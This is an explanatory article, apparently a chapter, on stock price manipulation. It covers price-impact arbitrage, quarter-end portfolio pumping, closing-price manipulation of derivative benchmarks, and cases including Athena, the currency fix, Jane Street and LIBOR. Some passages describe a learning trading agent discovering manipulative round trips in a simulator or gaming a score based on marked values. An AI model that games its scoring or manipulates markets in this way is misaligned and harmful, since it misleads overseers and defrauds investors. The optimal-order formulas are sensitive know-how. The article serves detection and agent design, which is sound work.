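A trader can exploit even linear price impact if its strength changes over time, by buying while the impact is strong and selling once it is weak. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a share starts at $10, and each share bought raises the price by $1 in the first two periods, but trades have no effect on the price in the third. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12 can then sell both at $12, for a profit of $1. If each purchase is q shares, the profit is q² dollars, so it has no upper limit.

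A trader can also profit from moving prices by trading two assets. Suppose that each purchase of share A raises its own price by $1 and the price of share B by 50 cents, while each purchase of B raises only B's price, by $1. Sales have the opposite effects. Huberman and Stanzl's trader buys three B, then eight A, then sells the three B and the eight A. The trader makes $9 on B and loses $8 on A, for a profit of $1. Ruling this out requires trades in A to affect B's price exactly as much as trades in B affect A's. A designer whose agent trades related assets should check these cross-effects too.

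### Why square-root impact isn't free money

The square-root law doesn't by itself show that anyone could make money this way, because the theorem is about permanent impact and much of the measured impact fades. Whether a round trip makes money then depends on both the shape of the impact curve and how fast the impact fades.

Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, worked out which combinations of price impact and fading are possible if trading costs can't be negative on average. If impact fades exponentially, losing the same fraction every minute, it must be linear in the trading rate. Slower fading can allow a curved response. If impact grows with the trading rate to the power δ and fades with time to the power −γ, then δ + γ must be at least one. In the Tokyo data, both δ and γ are one half, so their sum is exactly one, the minimum allowed.

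In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), the price responds linearly to the balance of buying and selling, but large orders have less than proportional impact because other traders push back against the move. Even so, no round trip makes a profit when costs are measured in logarithms of prices. So to work out whether moving the price pays, we need to know how the price recovers as well as the measured impact curve.

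If a simulator for training a trading agent makes square-root impact permanent, it contains profitable round trips that may not exist in the real market. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) showed in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that a learning agent can find trades of this kind. In their simulated market, each trade also has a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size. This cost limits the size of the best round trip but doesn't always make it unprofitable.

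Removing profitable round trips from a simulator doesn't protect a score based on marks. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) proves that no round trip is profitable, but the proof counts only the profit from buying and selling and explicitly leaves out changes in the value of what the trader already holds. The example fund gains from those changes. If it buys 125,000 shares at the close and sells them the next day with the same impact in reverse, it loses $7,812.50 on each trade. A manager might still make these trades if a bonus due that evening depends on the marked value of a million shares.

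## What fund managers do at the end of a quarter

If managers buy shares to lift their quarter-end valuations, their funds should earn unusually high returns on the last day of a quarter and unusually low returns the day after. The effect should be strongest in shares whose prices are easy to move, and at funds whose managers gain most from a higher return. Carhart and colleagues tested these predictions on US mutual funds of the 1980s and 1990s. Later researchers looked for the same pattern at hedge funds and in other countries, and studied what happened to it after regulators took an interest.

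### Up on the last day, down on the next

Carhart and colleagues started with nine indices from Lipper, a fund data company. Each one tracks funds that buy small, mid-sized or large companies in one of three styles: value (shares that look cheap), growth (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) or core (a mixture). The daily figures ran from July 1992 to July 2000. From each day's return they subtracted the return on funds that track the S&P 500. They called the remainder R and fitted this equation:

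R = b₀ + b₁YEND + b₂YBEG + b₃QEND + b₄QBEG + b₅MEND + b₆MBEG + error

YEND equals 1 on the last trading day of the year and 0 on every other day, and YBEG does the same for the first trading day of the new year. QEND and QBEG cover the other three quarter-ends, and MEND and MBEG the remaining month-ends. Since b₀ is the average on ordinary days, b₁ measures how much more a type of fund gained on the last day of the year than it usually did. Here are the results for five of the nine types, in basis points:

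| Type of fund | Last day of year | Next day | Last day of other quarters | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies, growth | +174 | −96 | +87 | −83 |
| Small companies, value | +141 | −30 | +59 | −33 |
| Mid-sized companies, growth | +157 | −78 | +69 | −82 |
| Large companies, growth | +37 | −33 | +15 | −17 |
| Large companies, value | +25 | −17 | +4 | +5 |

Small-company growth funds gained a total of 435 basis points a year at the four quarter-ends. At other month-ends, small-company funds gained only 21 to 28 basis points and lost almost none of that the next day. Something that happens every month, such as wages flowing into retirement accounts, is therefore unlikely to explain the quarter-end gains.

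A few extreme funds can skew an average, so Carhart and colleagues also collected daily returns for 2,829 individual funds from January 1985 to August 1997. About half of the funds beat the S&P 500 on an ordinary day, compared with 80 percent on the last day of the year and 37 percent on the next day. At the other quarter-ends, 62 percent beat it on the last day and 40 percent on the next.

The rise and the fall could still have had separate causes, but if a pushed price caused both, the funds that rose most should also have fallen most. The researchers checked this by comparing each fund's return with its own return the day before, for every day in the sample. Normally, a fund that beat another by 100 basis points one day beat it by about 4 the next. On the first day of a new year, it lagged by about 16, and on the first day of other quarters by about 13. This reversal test needs only daily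 valuations, so a designer could also run it on an AI trading agent's score. Most of the difference between funds on the last day did not reverse the next day, so pumping can't account for all of it.

### Why the best funds inflate most

The journalist Jason Zweig had described the year-end jump in *Money* magazine in 1997, and suggested that managers whose returns were just short of the S&P 500's were trying to beat it. Carhart and colleagues called this the benchmark-beating hypothesis. If it is right, too few funds should finish the year just below the index and too many just above it. Other researchers had found a similar pattern in company profits, which land just above analysts' forecasts more often than just below.

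Among 15,541 annual fund returns from 1985 to 1998, rounded to a tenth of a percent, 86 were a tenth below the index, 81 matched it and 74 were a tenth above, so there is no sign of bunching just above the index. Managers didn't seem to be avoiding small losses either, since 25 returns were a tenth below zero, 31 were exactly zero and 34 were a tenth above, and these differences were not significant. The test is rather insensitive, because the index also moves on the last day and a manager can't aim for a gap of a tenth of a percent. Managers also had little reason to try, since earlier research had found that beating the S&P 500 brought significant new money to pension fund managers but none to mutual funds.

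Funds with higher returns attract more new money, and the relationship is convex. An extra percentage point of return attracts far more money to a fund near the top of the rankings than to one in the middle. Wang (2017), in *Portfolio Pumping in Mutual Fund Families*, found that nearly all of the convexity is at the very top and that the relationship is roughly linear for other funds. The top funds therefore have a reason to shift returns from the next quarter into the current one, since they probably won't be at the top next quarter, when the same returns would attract less money.

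Suppose, for illustration, that each extra percentage point of return brings a top fund new money worth 2 percent of its assets, and brings any other fund 1 percent. A fund at the top this quarter has a 40 percent chance of being there next quarter. A point of return is worth 2 percent to it now and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 percent next quarter, so its manager's weight on next quarter, d, is 1.4/2 = 0.7. With gradual buying and linear price impact, a manager with that weight and a million shares would buy 750,000 more. A fund in the middle of the rankings, with a 20 percent chance of reaching the top next quarter, gets 1 percent per point now and can expect 1.2 percent next quarter, so its manager should leave the return where it is.

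The data fit this account, which Carhart and colleagues named "leaning for the tape" after runners at a finish line. The 5 percent of funds with the best returns for the year rose by an average of 111 basis points on the last day, while the rest rose by 62. The top funds then fell by 64 basis points and the rest by 35. When the researchers ranked funds by quarter, the ten best gained 17 basis points more than the others on the last day and lost 25 more on the next.

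Poor performers can also have a motive. Gallagher and colleagues found more pumping among Australian managers who were doing badly, and thought this fitted the way managers there are evaluated. Thresholds can matter too, if crossing them is rewarded. Morningstar, a research firm, rates funds from one to five stars on their past performance. In *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, Kim (2020) found that managers inflated month-end values when they were likely to finish near a cutoff between ratings, and that the pumping brought in money, especially in the month of an upgrade. An earlier version, *Do Mutual Fund Managers Care About Star Ratings?*, found that funds near a cutoff gained much more on the last day of the month than funds far from one, and lost part of the gain the next day.

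In *Portfolio Pumping and Fund Performance Ranking*, Li and Wu (2020) looked at pay more directly by collecting pay policies from 60 Chinese fund companies, which together managed 88 percent of the money in the country's active stock funds and stock-oriented mixed funds. Pumping was stronger at funds near critical points in the performance rankings. So the absence of bunching around the S&P 500 probably reflects the rewards US mutual funds faced, and it shouldn't reassure a designer who pays a bonus at a fixed threshold.

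### The last half-hour of trading

A manager who wants a high closing price has reason to buy as late as possible, because raising the price earlier gives other traders time to sell, and the manager may then have to buy more shares to raise it again. Carhart and colleagues looked for this timing in records of trades on the US exchanges from 1993 to 1999. They sorted companies into five groups by size and adjusted for overall market movements. Shares in the smallest companies rose 112 basis points more than usual in the last half-hour of the year, and 26 basis points more than usual in the last half-hour of other quarters. For the largest companies, the corresponding figures were 14 and 6 basis points.

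The number of trades in that half-hour was 17 percent above normal at year-end and 14 percent above normal at other quarter-ends. At ordinary month-ends the increase was about 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The extra trading peaked in the last five minutes.

A fund manager can mark up a share in two ways. The cheap way is to place a tiny buy order just before the close, hoping it will be the last trade of the day. The order goes through at the ask, the price sellers are offering, so it can raise the mark only by the small gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. The expensive way is to place many orders and move the whole market for the share. On an ordinary day, about 22 percent of shares closed at the ask or higher. That figure rose by 4 percentage points at quarter-ends but by only 2 at year-end, when prices jumped most, so tiny last-second orders can't explain much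 of the year-end jump.

Exchange records don't identify buyers, so to connect the price jumps to mutual funds, Carhart and colleagues looked at the portfolios that funds disclosed between 1989 and 1995. They compared shares held by the year's top tenth of funds with other shares of similar size and recent performance. The return on the last trading day of the year minus the return on the next trading day was 51 basis points higher for the top funds' shares. This difference counts a temporary price rise twice, once when it happens and once when it reverses, so the extra price inflation was about 25 basis points. The effect was clearest for mid-sized companies and absent for the largest. The disclosed portfolios were sometimes months old by December, which probably makes the link look weaker than it was.

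A footnote in the same paper changes the arithmetic of pumping. Nearly all US mutual funds calculate their net asset value from the positions they held before that day's trades. Shares bought on the last day of the quarter therefore don't enter that evening's net asset value at all, and the purchase can raise it only through the price of the shares the fund already had. In the linear model, this quarter's gain shrinks from Lq(Q + q/2) to LqQ, and next quarter's loss becomes LqQ + Lq²/2. The best order is then

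q = Q(1 − d)/d

At d = 0.9, the manager of the example fund buys 111,111 shares instead of 125,000. There is now also a limit to how many shares an impatient manager would buy, because the new shares no longer show a gain before the quarter closes. At d = 0.5, the best order is one million shares, whereas before there was no best order.

### Hedge funds do it too

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, and their managers usually take a share of the profits as a fee. The funds don't publish a daily net asset value, so researchers have to study the shares the funds own. US firms that manage more than $100 million of listed shares and similar securities must report their holdings every quarter. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, used these reports for 2000 to 2010 to rank shares by how much of each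 company hedge funds owned. The 25% of shares with the highest hedge fund ownership rose an abnormal 30 basis points on the last day of the quarter and fell 25 basis points the next day.

About half of the rise came in the last 20 minutes of trading and disappeared in the first ten minutes of trading the next morning. Purchases of the size that institutions typically make also increased in the last ten minutes before the close, without a matching increase in sales of that size.

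In a draft that covers the years to 2009, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2011) calculated a "blip" for each hedge fund firm, which is the return on its reported shares on the last day of the quarter minus their return on the next day. The average blip was 52 basis points after subtracting the market's return. It was larger at small firms and at firms with few holdings, where raising the price of one holding adds more to the total return. Last-day returns were about 15 basis points higher at firms near the top of the year's rankings than at others, and also at firms that had lost more than 2 percent that month. Convex flows explain the higher returns at the top-ranked firms. The firms with losses may have wanted to keep a large loss off their record.

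Pumping seems to be associated with other misconduct. Earlier research had found that hedge funds report suspiciously few small losses and many small gains, a pattern that Carhart and colleagues did not find at mutual funds. Ben-David and colleagues found that this pattern was stronger at firms with large blips. A firm with a large blip in one quarter was also more likely to have one in the next, but the correlation was only about 0.11, so one quarter's blip is weak evidence against a particular firm.

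Even a small hedge fund could afford to move a share's price. In the 2011 draft, the researchers measured how much trading accompanied a 1 percent price move in the final ten seconds of each month. It was under $500,000 for the less liquid half of shares, and between $1 million and $10 million for the closing trade itself. The amount of trading that accompanies a price move isn't quite the same as the cost of causing one.

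### Buying more or selling less

*The Year-End Trading Activities of Institutional Investors* (Hu, McLean and colleagues, 2014) uses records of institutions' actual trades, which Carhart and colleagues and Ben-David and colleagues had to infer mainly from prices and holdings. The records came directly from institutions' trading systems and ran from 1999 to 2010, according to Ang's (2014) summary for the CFA Institute. Hu and colleagues compared each institution's purchases and sales on the last day of a month with its own average over the month's last five days. They found that, unexpectedly, institutions bought less than usual at year-end, and that prices rose because selling fell by even more than buying.

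An earlier version, *Tape Painting* (Hu, McLean and colleagues, 2008), gives more detail for 1999 to 2005, when its sample included more than 300 institutions, which accounted for 7 to 10 percent of all US trading volume. The average institution sold 33 percent less on the last day of the year than on other month-ends, and 17 percent less on the last day of a quarter. As a result, purchases made up 62 percent of its trading on the last day of the year, compared with 52 percent at other month-ends. Sales rose again in the first days of the new quarter. Institutions bought unusually heavily only in shares in which they already held an unusually large position.

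Postponing a sale is a cheaper way to keep a price up. Suppose the manager of the example fund planned to sell 50,000 shares on the last afternoon of the quarter but waits until the next morning. The closing price is 5 cents higher than it would have been, which adds $50,000 to the reported value of a million shares. The manager pays no extra commission and places no order that afternoon for a regulator to see.

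The drop in selling doesn't by itself show manipulation. December holidays and investors who wait until January to sell, so that they pay tax on the gain a year later, can't fully explain the imbalance, because holidays should reduce buying as much as selling and neither reason applies at the end of June. But Hu and colleagues found similar results for pension plans and other institutions that invest their own money and have less reason to impress outsiders. When they gave more weight to institutions that trade more, the drop in selling disappeared at ordinary quarter-ends and remained only at year-end. Their strongest evidence for deliberate pumping is that institutions bought more of the shares they already held in bulk. This is also consistent with the late buying that Ben-David and colleagues observed, since a few firms can push up a few prices on a day when the average institution buys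 nothing extra.

### Could the pattern be innocent?

Tax is the oldest explanation for strange prices in late December. Investors sell losing shares before the year ends so they can deduct the losses, and prices recover once the selling stops. This probably does affect small companies. In the exchange data of Carhart and colleagues, small companies' shares jumped on the last day of the year without a matching fall the next day, as you would expect if a January recovery was offsetting the fall. The fall is clear at the other three quarter-ends, which have no tax deadline.

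Managers may also window-dress, buying recent winners and selling losers to make their next disclosed portfolio look better. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this in institutions' trades, but Lynch, Puckett and Yan (2014), in *Institutions and the turn-of-the-year effect*, found that pension funds sold small, poorly performing shares in the last days of December. Such selling pushes prices down, so it can't have caused a rise.

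Ben-David and colleagues found evidence that the price rises weren't simply caused by funds investing new money. Such purchases would have raised prices, and the shares would have appeared in the funds' holdings at the end of the quarter. The researchers therefore used older holdings. Shares that hedge funds had owned at the end of March still rose on the last day of April and fell the next day, though by less. The effect also wasn't stronger for firms with large inflows.

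It is harder to work out who pushed prices up. Funds hold many of the same shares, so one manager's buying can raise the returns of dozens of funds whose managers did nothing. The buyer could also be a trader whose derivative payout depends on the closing price. So although 80 percent of funds beat the index on the last day of the year, the share of managers who pushed up prices may be smaller. Carhart and colleagues concluded that mutual funds' marking up explains "some, if not all" of the inflation.

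RT Capital Management, a Canadian firm, admitted to marking up shares at month-ends and quarter-ends between October 1998 and March 1999, and paid C$3.08 million to settle. Carhart and colleagues note that investigators suspected its managers of placing the orders through outside accounts, in which case the funds' own trading records would not have shown them.

### What happened when regulators took notice

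The pattern weakened among mutual funds after regulators began looking for it, which suggests it was not a harmless side effect of the calendar. In August 2001 the SEC fined ABN Amro and Oechsle, the two advisers it censured over pumping, $200,000 each. It also fined the portfolio manager involved $75,000 and suspended them for a year, according to Hu and colleagues. *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds* (Duong and Meschke, 2020) tracked the practice by measuring how well the level and concentration of mutual fund ownership explained temporary price rises at quarter-ends. Pumping increased between 1997 and 2001, particularly among the best and worst performers, and then dropped sharply. Duong and Meschke thought the most likely cause of the drop was academic and press attention, which led to pressure from investors and action by the SEC. The 2011 hedge fund draft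 supports this timing, since the shares with the highest mutual fund ownership showed no quarter-end jump in data for 2000 to 2009.

Some of the pumping may have moved to sister funds after 2002. Wang argues that fund companies began using their less successful funds to buy shares that their star funds already held, so the stars' managers never placed suspicious orders. Wang defined stars as the top fifth of funds over the first eleven months of the year, and measured how heavily each star's sister funds bought its holdings, relative to those shares' trading volume.

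Before 2002, quarter-end reversals were largest among the star funds that bought the most of the stocks they already held, and help from sister funds made no difference. After 2002, reversals were largest among the star funds that got the most help from sister funds, and a fund's own buying made no difference. The tenth of star funds with the most help beat other star funds by 6 basis points on the last day of the year and lagged them by 6 the next day. At other quarter-ends, they beat them by 5 basis points and then lagged them by 4.

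The helpers seem to have been rewarded. The non-star funds that gave their company's stars the most support took in 1.8 percent more new money in the next quarter, about $24 million, than funds with similar performance that gave the least. Fund companies decide which funds to advertise, so they have a way to reward the helpers. Two findings count against the simpler explanation that all of a company's managers follow the same research and buy the same shares. The extra money was larger when the purchases were of shares outside the star's ten biggest holdings, which few investors look at, and funds that bought the favourite shares of another company's stars got no extra money.

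One weakness of the study is that Wang used quarterly holdings, which show that a fund bought a share during the quarter but not whether it bought on the last afternoon. The effect is also small compared with the 53 basis points by which the average fund in Carhart and colleagues' study jumped at year-end. Still, it persists across about twelve years of daily returns, and Wang (2024), the version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, also reports that the prices of shares bought this way reversed strongly at quarter-ends.

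Pumping may also have moved to other dates. Kim found that after scrutiny increased, the pumping aimed at Morningstar ratings largely shifted from quarter-ends and year-ends to ordinary month-ends, which attract less attention.

A third possible shift is from buying to holding back sales. In 2003 US authorities investigated more than twenty fund companies over a different abuse, which let favoured clients trade fund shares late or exploit out-of-date prices. From that year, the institutions studied by Hu and colleagues bought 16 percent less and sold 14 percent less on the last day of a quarter than they had before. Hu and colleagues suggest that managers gave up conspicuous buying and held back sales instead. But buying and selling fell by about the same amount, so the institutions may simply have traded less.

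Hedge funds took longer to change, but on average they seem to have stopped manipulating prices at the end of the quarter. In *Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?*, Cui and Kolokolova (2025) confirmed the pattern for 2000 to 2010 but found no evidence of it from 2011 to 2019. They link the decline partly to SEC lawsuits against hedge funds and to press coverage of hedge fund fraud. They also found that the reward had disappeared, because investors no longer put more money into hedge funds whose portfolios had done well at the end of the quarter. That is a correlation, and investors may have stopped responding because they had learned to distrust those returns. In Australia, quarter-end price changes also became less severe, which Gallagher and colleagues credit to both closer scrutiny and improvements in how the market operates.

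Individual managers may still manipulate prices even if the average effect across funds is zero. In 2014 the SEC charged the owner of Archer Advisors, a Minneapolis hedge fund firm, and an employee with conspiring to manipulate the price of the firm's largest holding, CyberOptics. According to Seven Pillars Institute's *Financial Ethics 101*, the inflated results deceived investors into keeping their money in the fund or adding to it. Both the formula for the best order and the hedge fund data would lead an investigator to look first at funds with one dominant holding in a small company.

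## What traders do when a closing price settles their contracts

Fund managers who push up a price at quarter-end raise the reported value of shares they already own, but much of that gain disappears the next morning. Traders can make a lasting gain if they hold contracts that settle in cash, as many futures, options and swaps do. On a set date, one side pays the other an amount based on a benchmark, often a closing price. If a trader moves the price that day, the payment is based on the moved price, and it doesn't change when the price falls back because the contract has already expired.

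These contracts can cover far more of an asset than people trade. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2018) gives the example of a Chicago cattle future that pays 50,000 times an index of the average price per pound of cattle sold in the US over the past seven days. Traders don't deliver cattle under the contract, so they can hold contracts on many more cattle than farmers sell in a week. Someone with a large contract position may be willing to lose money in the small market that sets the price in order to make more on the contracts.

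### When the loss is worth taking

Suppose a trader holds contracts on C shares, so they gain C dollars for each extra dollar on the closing price. As in the example fund, each share they buy raises the price by L dollars until the next day. The trader gradually buys q shares before the close and sells them the next day.

The contracts pay an extra CLq. The trader overpays by Lq²/2 when buying, and loses the same amount again when selling, because the sales push the price down. Fees cost f dollars for each share bought and sold. The profit is

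q × [L(C − q) − f]

A small enough order is therefore profitable whenever LC is greater than f.

If the contracts cover two million of the example shares, buying 100,000 shares lifts the close from $20 to $20.10 and the contracts pay an extra $200,000. The trader loses $10,000 on the shares and pays $2,000 in fees, at 2 cents a share, which leaves a profit of $188,000. Here LC is $2, a hundred times the fee per share. If the share price were a hundred times harder to move, LC would be only 2 cents, equal to the fee, and the trader would have nothing to gain.

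The weight on the next period, d, doesn't appear in this formula. Unlike the example fund, this trader makes real money from whoever is on the other side of the contracts, and keeps it when the price falls the next day. Scoring an agent over several years instead of one quarter therefore removes much of the incentive to pump a portfolio, but doesn't reduce the incentive to move a closing price that settles contracts.

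### How large a contract market can safely grow

The formula takes L as given. Zhang works out how far traders would push a benchmark when everyone's willingness to trade determines how easily it moves. In the model, an auction sets the benchmark, and each trader wants more of the asset as its price falls. A trader's capacity share, s, is the extra amount they would buy if the price fell slightly, divided by the extra amount that all traders together would buy.

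Zhang shows that a trader with capacity share s buys roughly s extra units of the asset for each unit of contracts they hold. Someone with contracts on 1,000 ounces of gold would buy about 100 extra ounces if their share were one tenth, and about 333 if it were one third. In a competitive market, buying hardly moves the price, because many others are ready to sell, and it leaves the trader with gold they didn't want. Traders whose contracts gain from a lower price sell instead.

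So the size of a contract market is a poor guide to its risk of manipulation. Using US data on large futures traders, Zhang estimates that the largest trader's capacity share ranges from about one tenth to one third, depending on the market. Where the share is one tenth, contracts could cover around ten times the volume of the underlying trade before manipulation became a serious problem. If bidders in London's twice-daily gold auction held contracts on five to ten times the gold sold there, manipulation would add only about 4 to 15 percent to the variance of price changes between auctions.

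The VIX is much more vulnerable. This index measures the stock market volatility that traders expect, and its settlement value depends partly on options that hardly anyone trades. Zhang's model predicts that manipulation would add about 22 times as much variance to the index as true changes in volatility do. Zhang also cites a 2018 study by Griffin and Shams, which found that trading in these options jumps on the days when the VIX settles.

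### How often traders push closing prices

Regulators miss most manipulation, so researchers can't measure it just by counting cases. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimated the total from the cases that regulators prosecuted. They searched US and Canadian legal records from 1997 to 2009 and found eight cases with 184 usable instances of manipulation, each involving one stock on one day. They compared these with about 1.25 million other closing prices on the same exchanges.

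Their method jointly estimates who manipulates and who gets caught. They illustrate it with a group of 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators, who are all unusually willing to take risks. Regulators catch nine of the ten with low IQs but only one of the ten with high IQs, so counting only those caught gives ten manipulators instead of 20. But nine of the ten risk-takers in the low-IQ half are known manipulators. If the same proportion of the ten risk-takers in the high-IQ half manipulate, that half also has nine manipulators, and the estimate rises to 18.

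The method, applied to the real data, implies that traders manipulate about 1.1 percent of closing prices, or two to three a year for the average share. Regulators missed or didn't prosecute 308 to 326 instances for every one they prosecuted. Manipulation was most likely in shares with moderate or low trading volume. The prices of the most heavily traded shares are hard to move, and the least traded shares usually offer too little to gain. Larger regulatory budgets also seemed to help, as a 1 percent increase was associated with 2 percent less manipulation.

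The total is much less certain than the range of 308 to 326 suggests. When Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out one legal case at a time, their model still identified the prosecuted closing prices in that case with high accuracy. But this only shows that the model detects the kind of manipulation regulators already prosecute, and nobody knows whether unprosecuted manipulation looks similar. The study also offers little direct evidence about contracts. Shares with listed options were not significantly more likely to be manipulated, although such shares also tend to trade heavily, which could hide an effect. The link to fund managers was clearer, since manipulation was more likely at month-ends and quarter-ends in shares that mutual funds owned heavily.

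In *Measuring closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007) used 160 prosecuted instances to estimate how far manipulators move prices. They measured how much more each share rose at the end of the manipulated day than it usually did, then subtracted the same difference for other shares on the exchange. They also compared manipulated shares with similar ones on the same day. The two methods gave an extra rise of 1.6 to 2.5 percent, about five times the usual movement at that time of day. Trades were more than three times as frequent as usual, and the next morning prices fell back by about the amount of the extra rise. The example fund's 10-cent push, at 0.5 percent, is much smaller than these rises.

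Regulators are more likely to notice a large jump, so the average undetected push is probably smaller than the average prosecuted one. This bias is limited because investigators who caught a trader usually searched that trader's records and found further instances. Some of the prosecuted attempts in the 2014 study failed to raise the price at all, and others only reduced a fall.

Hillion and Suominen (2004), whose work the 2007 paper describes, modelled brokers who push the closing price to make their own work look better, rather than to profit from contracts or raise fund returns. A customer who asked a broker to buy shares may compare the price paid with that day's close. If the broker paid $20.05 and the share closes at $20, the customer may think they paid too much, but a close of $20.10 makes the same purchase look cheap. Hillion and Suominen found that on the Paris stock exchange, volatility,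 trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices rose mainly in the last minute of the day, and they attributed this to manipulation. Other traders also have reasons to trade then, so the timing alone doesn't identify brokers as the cause.

In the laboratory market that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, the possibility of manipulation made it harder for participants to trade without moving the price, even when no one manipulated it. Some ordinary traders also tried to profit by trading against the manipulators.

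### More trading at the close

Closing prices matter more as more investors trade at them. In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, opened a consultation on the growing concentration of share trading at the end of the day. *IOSCO Consults on Concentration of Equities Trading at Close* (Markets Media, 2026) reports IOSCO's warning that larger closing auctions may help markets find accurate prices but may also make manipulation easier. *End of Day Volumes Expected to Grow Further* (Basar, 2026) reports that the value traded in closing auctions generally rose between 2020 and 2025. Investors in many countries also increasingly use services that fill their orders at the closing price outside the auction.

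These two trends affect LC differently. More orders in the auction make the price harder to move, so L falls. But an investor who gets the closing price outside the auction adds to the money that depends on that price without adding orders to the auction. If the money at stake grows faster than the auction, traders have a stronger incentive to push the price.

GFMA, which represents banks and asset managers, sees little need for major changes. In its reply to IOSCO, GFMA (2026) attributes the shift mainly to the growth of index funds and warns regulators against restricting services that guarantee the closing price, some of which its members sell. It supports closer monitoring on days when indices change their members or derivatives expire, because the incentive to manipulate is greatest then. IOSCO's comment period closed on 21 August 2026.

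### Athena and the last two seconds

The SEC (2014) announced its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, one whose computers place orders within fractions of a second. It found that Athena Capital Research had used an algorithm code-named Gravy to place large numbers of aggressive orders in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months.

The business behind these trades was lawful. *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* explains that Nasdaq announces before the close whether its closing auction has more orders to buy or to sell, and that Athena's algorithm aimed to profit from such imbalances. If there were too many buyers, for example, Athena could agree to sell at the closing price, buy the shares it needed shortly before the close, and profit from the difference. Aggressive buying in the final seconds raised the price Athena would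 receive for all of its shares, including those it had bought earlier for less.

Athena's trades made up more than 70 percent of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares in those final seconds, according to Fox Business' *SEC Charges High-frequency Trading Firm For Orders At End Of The Day* (2014). The firm paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

People at Athena had designed the Gravy algorithm and written about it in internal emails. The SEC pointed to emails that described the algorithm's effect on prices as "owning the game". Without those emails, Athena could more easily have argued that it was only buying the shares it had to deliver.

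### The four o'clock currency fix

Banks faced a similar incentive in the currency market. A fund that needs to exchange dollars for euros often asks its bank for the rate at the 4 pm London fix, a benchmark that WM/Reuters calculated at the time from trades in a one-minute window. The bank agrees to sell the euros at that rate before it is set, then buys them in the market. It makes money if the fix is higher than the average price it paid.

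Even ordinary buying can bring a profit when a benchmark exchange rate, or fix, sets the price. Suppose a bank has promised to sell a client 100 million euros at the fix, and buying them gradually moves the rate from $1.2500 to $1.2510. The bank pays about $1.2505 per euro on average and receives $1.2510, so it earns around $50,000 because its own purchases moved the benchmark. It has no unwanted euros to sell afterwards, which makes this cheaper than buying shares to influence a contract. The purchase is not improper in itself, because the bank needs the euros to fill the client's order.

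The misconduct was that traders also used private chat rooms to tell traders at rival banks about their clients' orders and to coordinate trading before the fix. In November 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered the same five to pay more than $1.4 billion for attempting to manipulate currency benchmarks. Regulators used the chat messages as evidence of the traders' intent, which the trades alone did not show.

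### India's case against Jane Street

The most prominent current case involves Jane Street, a US trading firm, and Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. On 3 July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued an interim order accusing the firm of manipulating the index to profit from options on it. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about 48.4 billion rupees ($503 million).

SEBI's leading example was 17 January 2024. It said Jane Street bought bank shares and futures heavily in the morning, which held up the index while the firm built a much larger options position that would gain from a fall. Later that day, the firm sold what it had bought. SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options. SEBI alleged that on some other days the firm traded heavily late in the session to influence the closing index when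 options expired.

Jane Street denies manipulation. In September 2026 it told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that earlier surveillance reports by SEBI and India's National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). The next month, its lawyer argued that the bank shares moved regardless of what the firm did, and that they rose while it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026).

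That argument has some force, because the case depends on the trades having moved the index. But a share can rise while someone is selling it and still rise less than it otherwise would have. To settle the point, the tribunal would need an estimate of what prices would have done without Jane Street's orders. It can't settle it from the size of the options profit, because a firm that correctly expected the index to fall would also have profited. Traders who exploit price differences between an index's shares and its options also routinely take opposite positions in the two.

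The tribunal hasn't ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated anything. The firm wants the order logs, including the names of those it traded with. SEBI says it has already provided everything it relied on and that the names are irrelevant because it hasn't accused anyone of colluding with the firm. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on this request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI lifted its trading ban after Jane Street deposited the disputed sum in escrow, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October.

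### Benchmarks made from statements

Traders can also move a benchmark without buying or selling anything. LIBOR, which for decades determined the payments on mortgages, company loans and swaps, was calculated from a panel of banks' daily estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. On a panel of sixteen, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

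A bank that raised its own figure by 0.08 percentage points could move the benchmark by at most 0.01 points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, a 0.01-point move was worth $250,000, and the bank did not have to lose money on trades to cause it. In 2012 Barclays paid about £290 million to US and UK authorities after its traders asked the colleagues who submitted its figures for rates that suited the traders' positions.

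Borrowing costs were uncertain, so a bank could often defend several figures as honest. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders over LIBOR and its euro equivalent. The trial judges had told the juries that a figure influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that the juries should have decided whether such a figure was honest.

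### Proving intent

The law often has to separate manipulation from ordinary trading by the trader's purpose. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) note that many innocent reasons for trading produce the same orders and price movements. Regulators often need recorded phone calls or emails to prove that someone meant to move the price, and without that evidence they sometimes just warn the suspect. The SEC brought the Athena case under US rules against fraud, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, according to Mondaq's *SEC brings first enforcement action for market manipulation through high frequency trading*.

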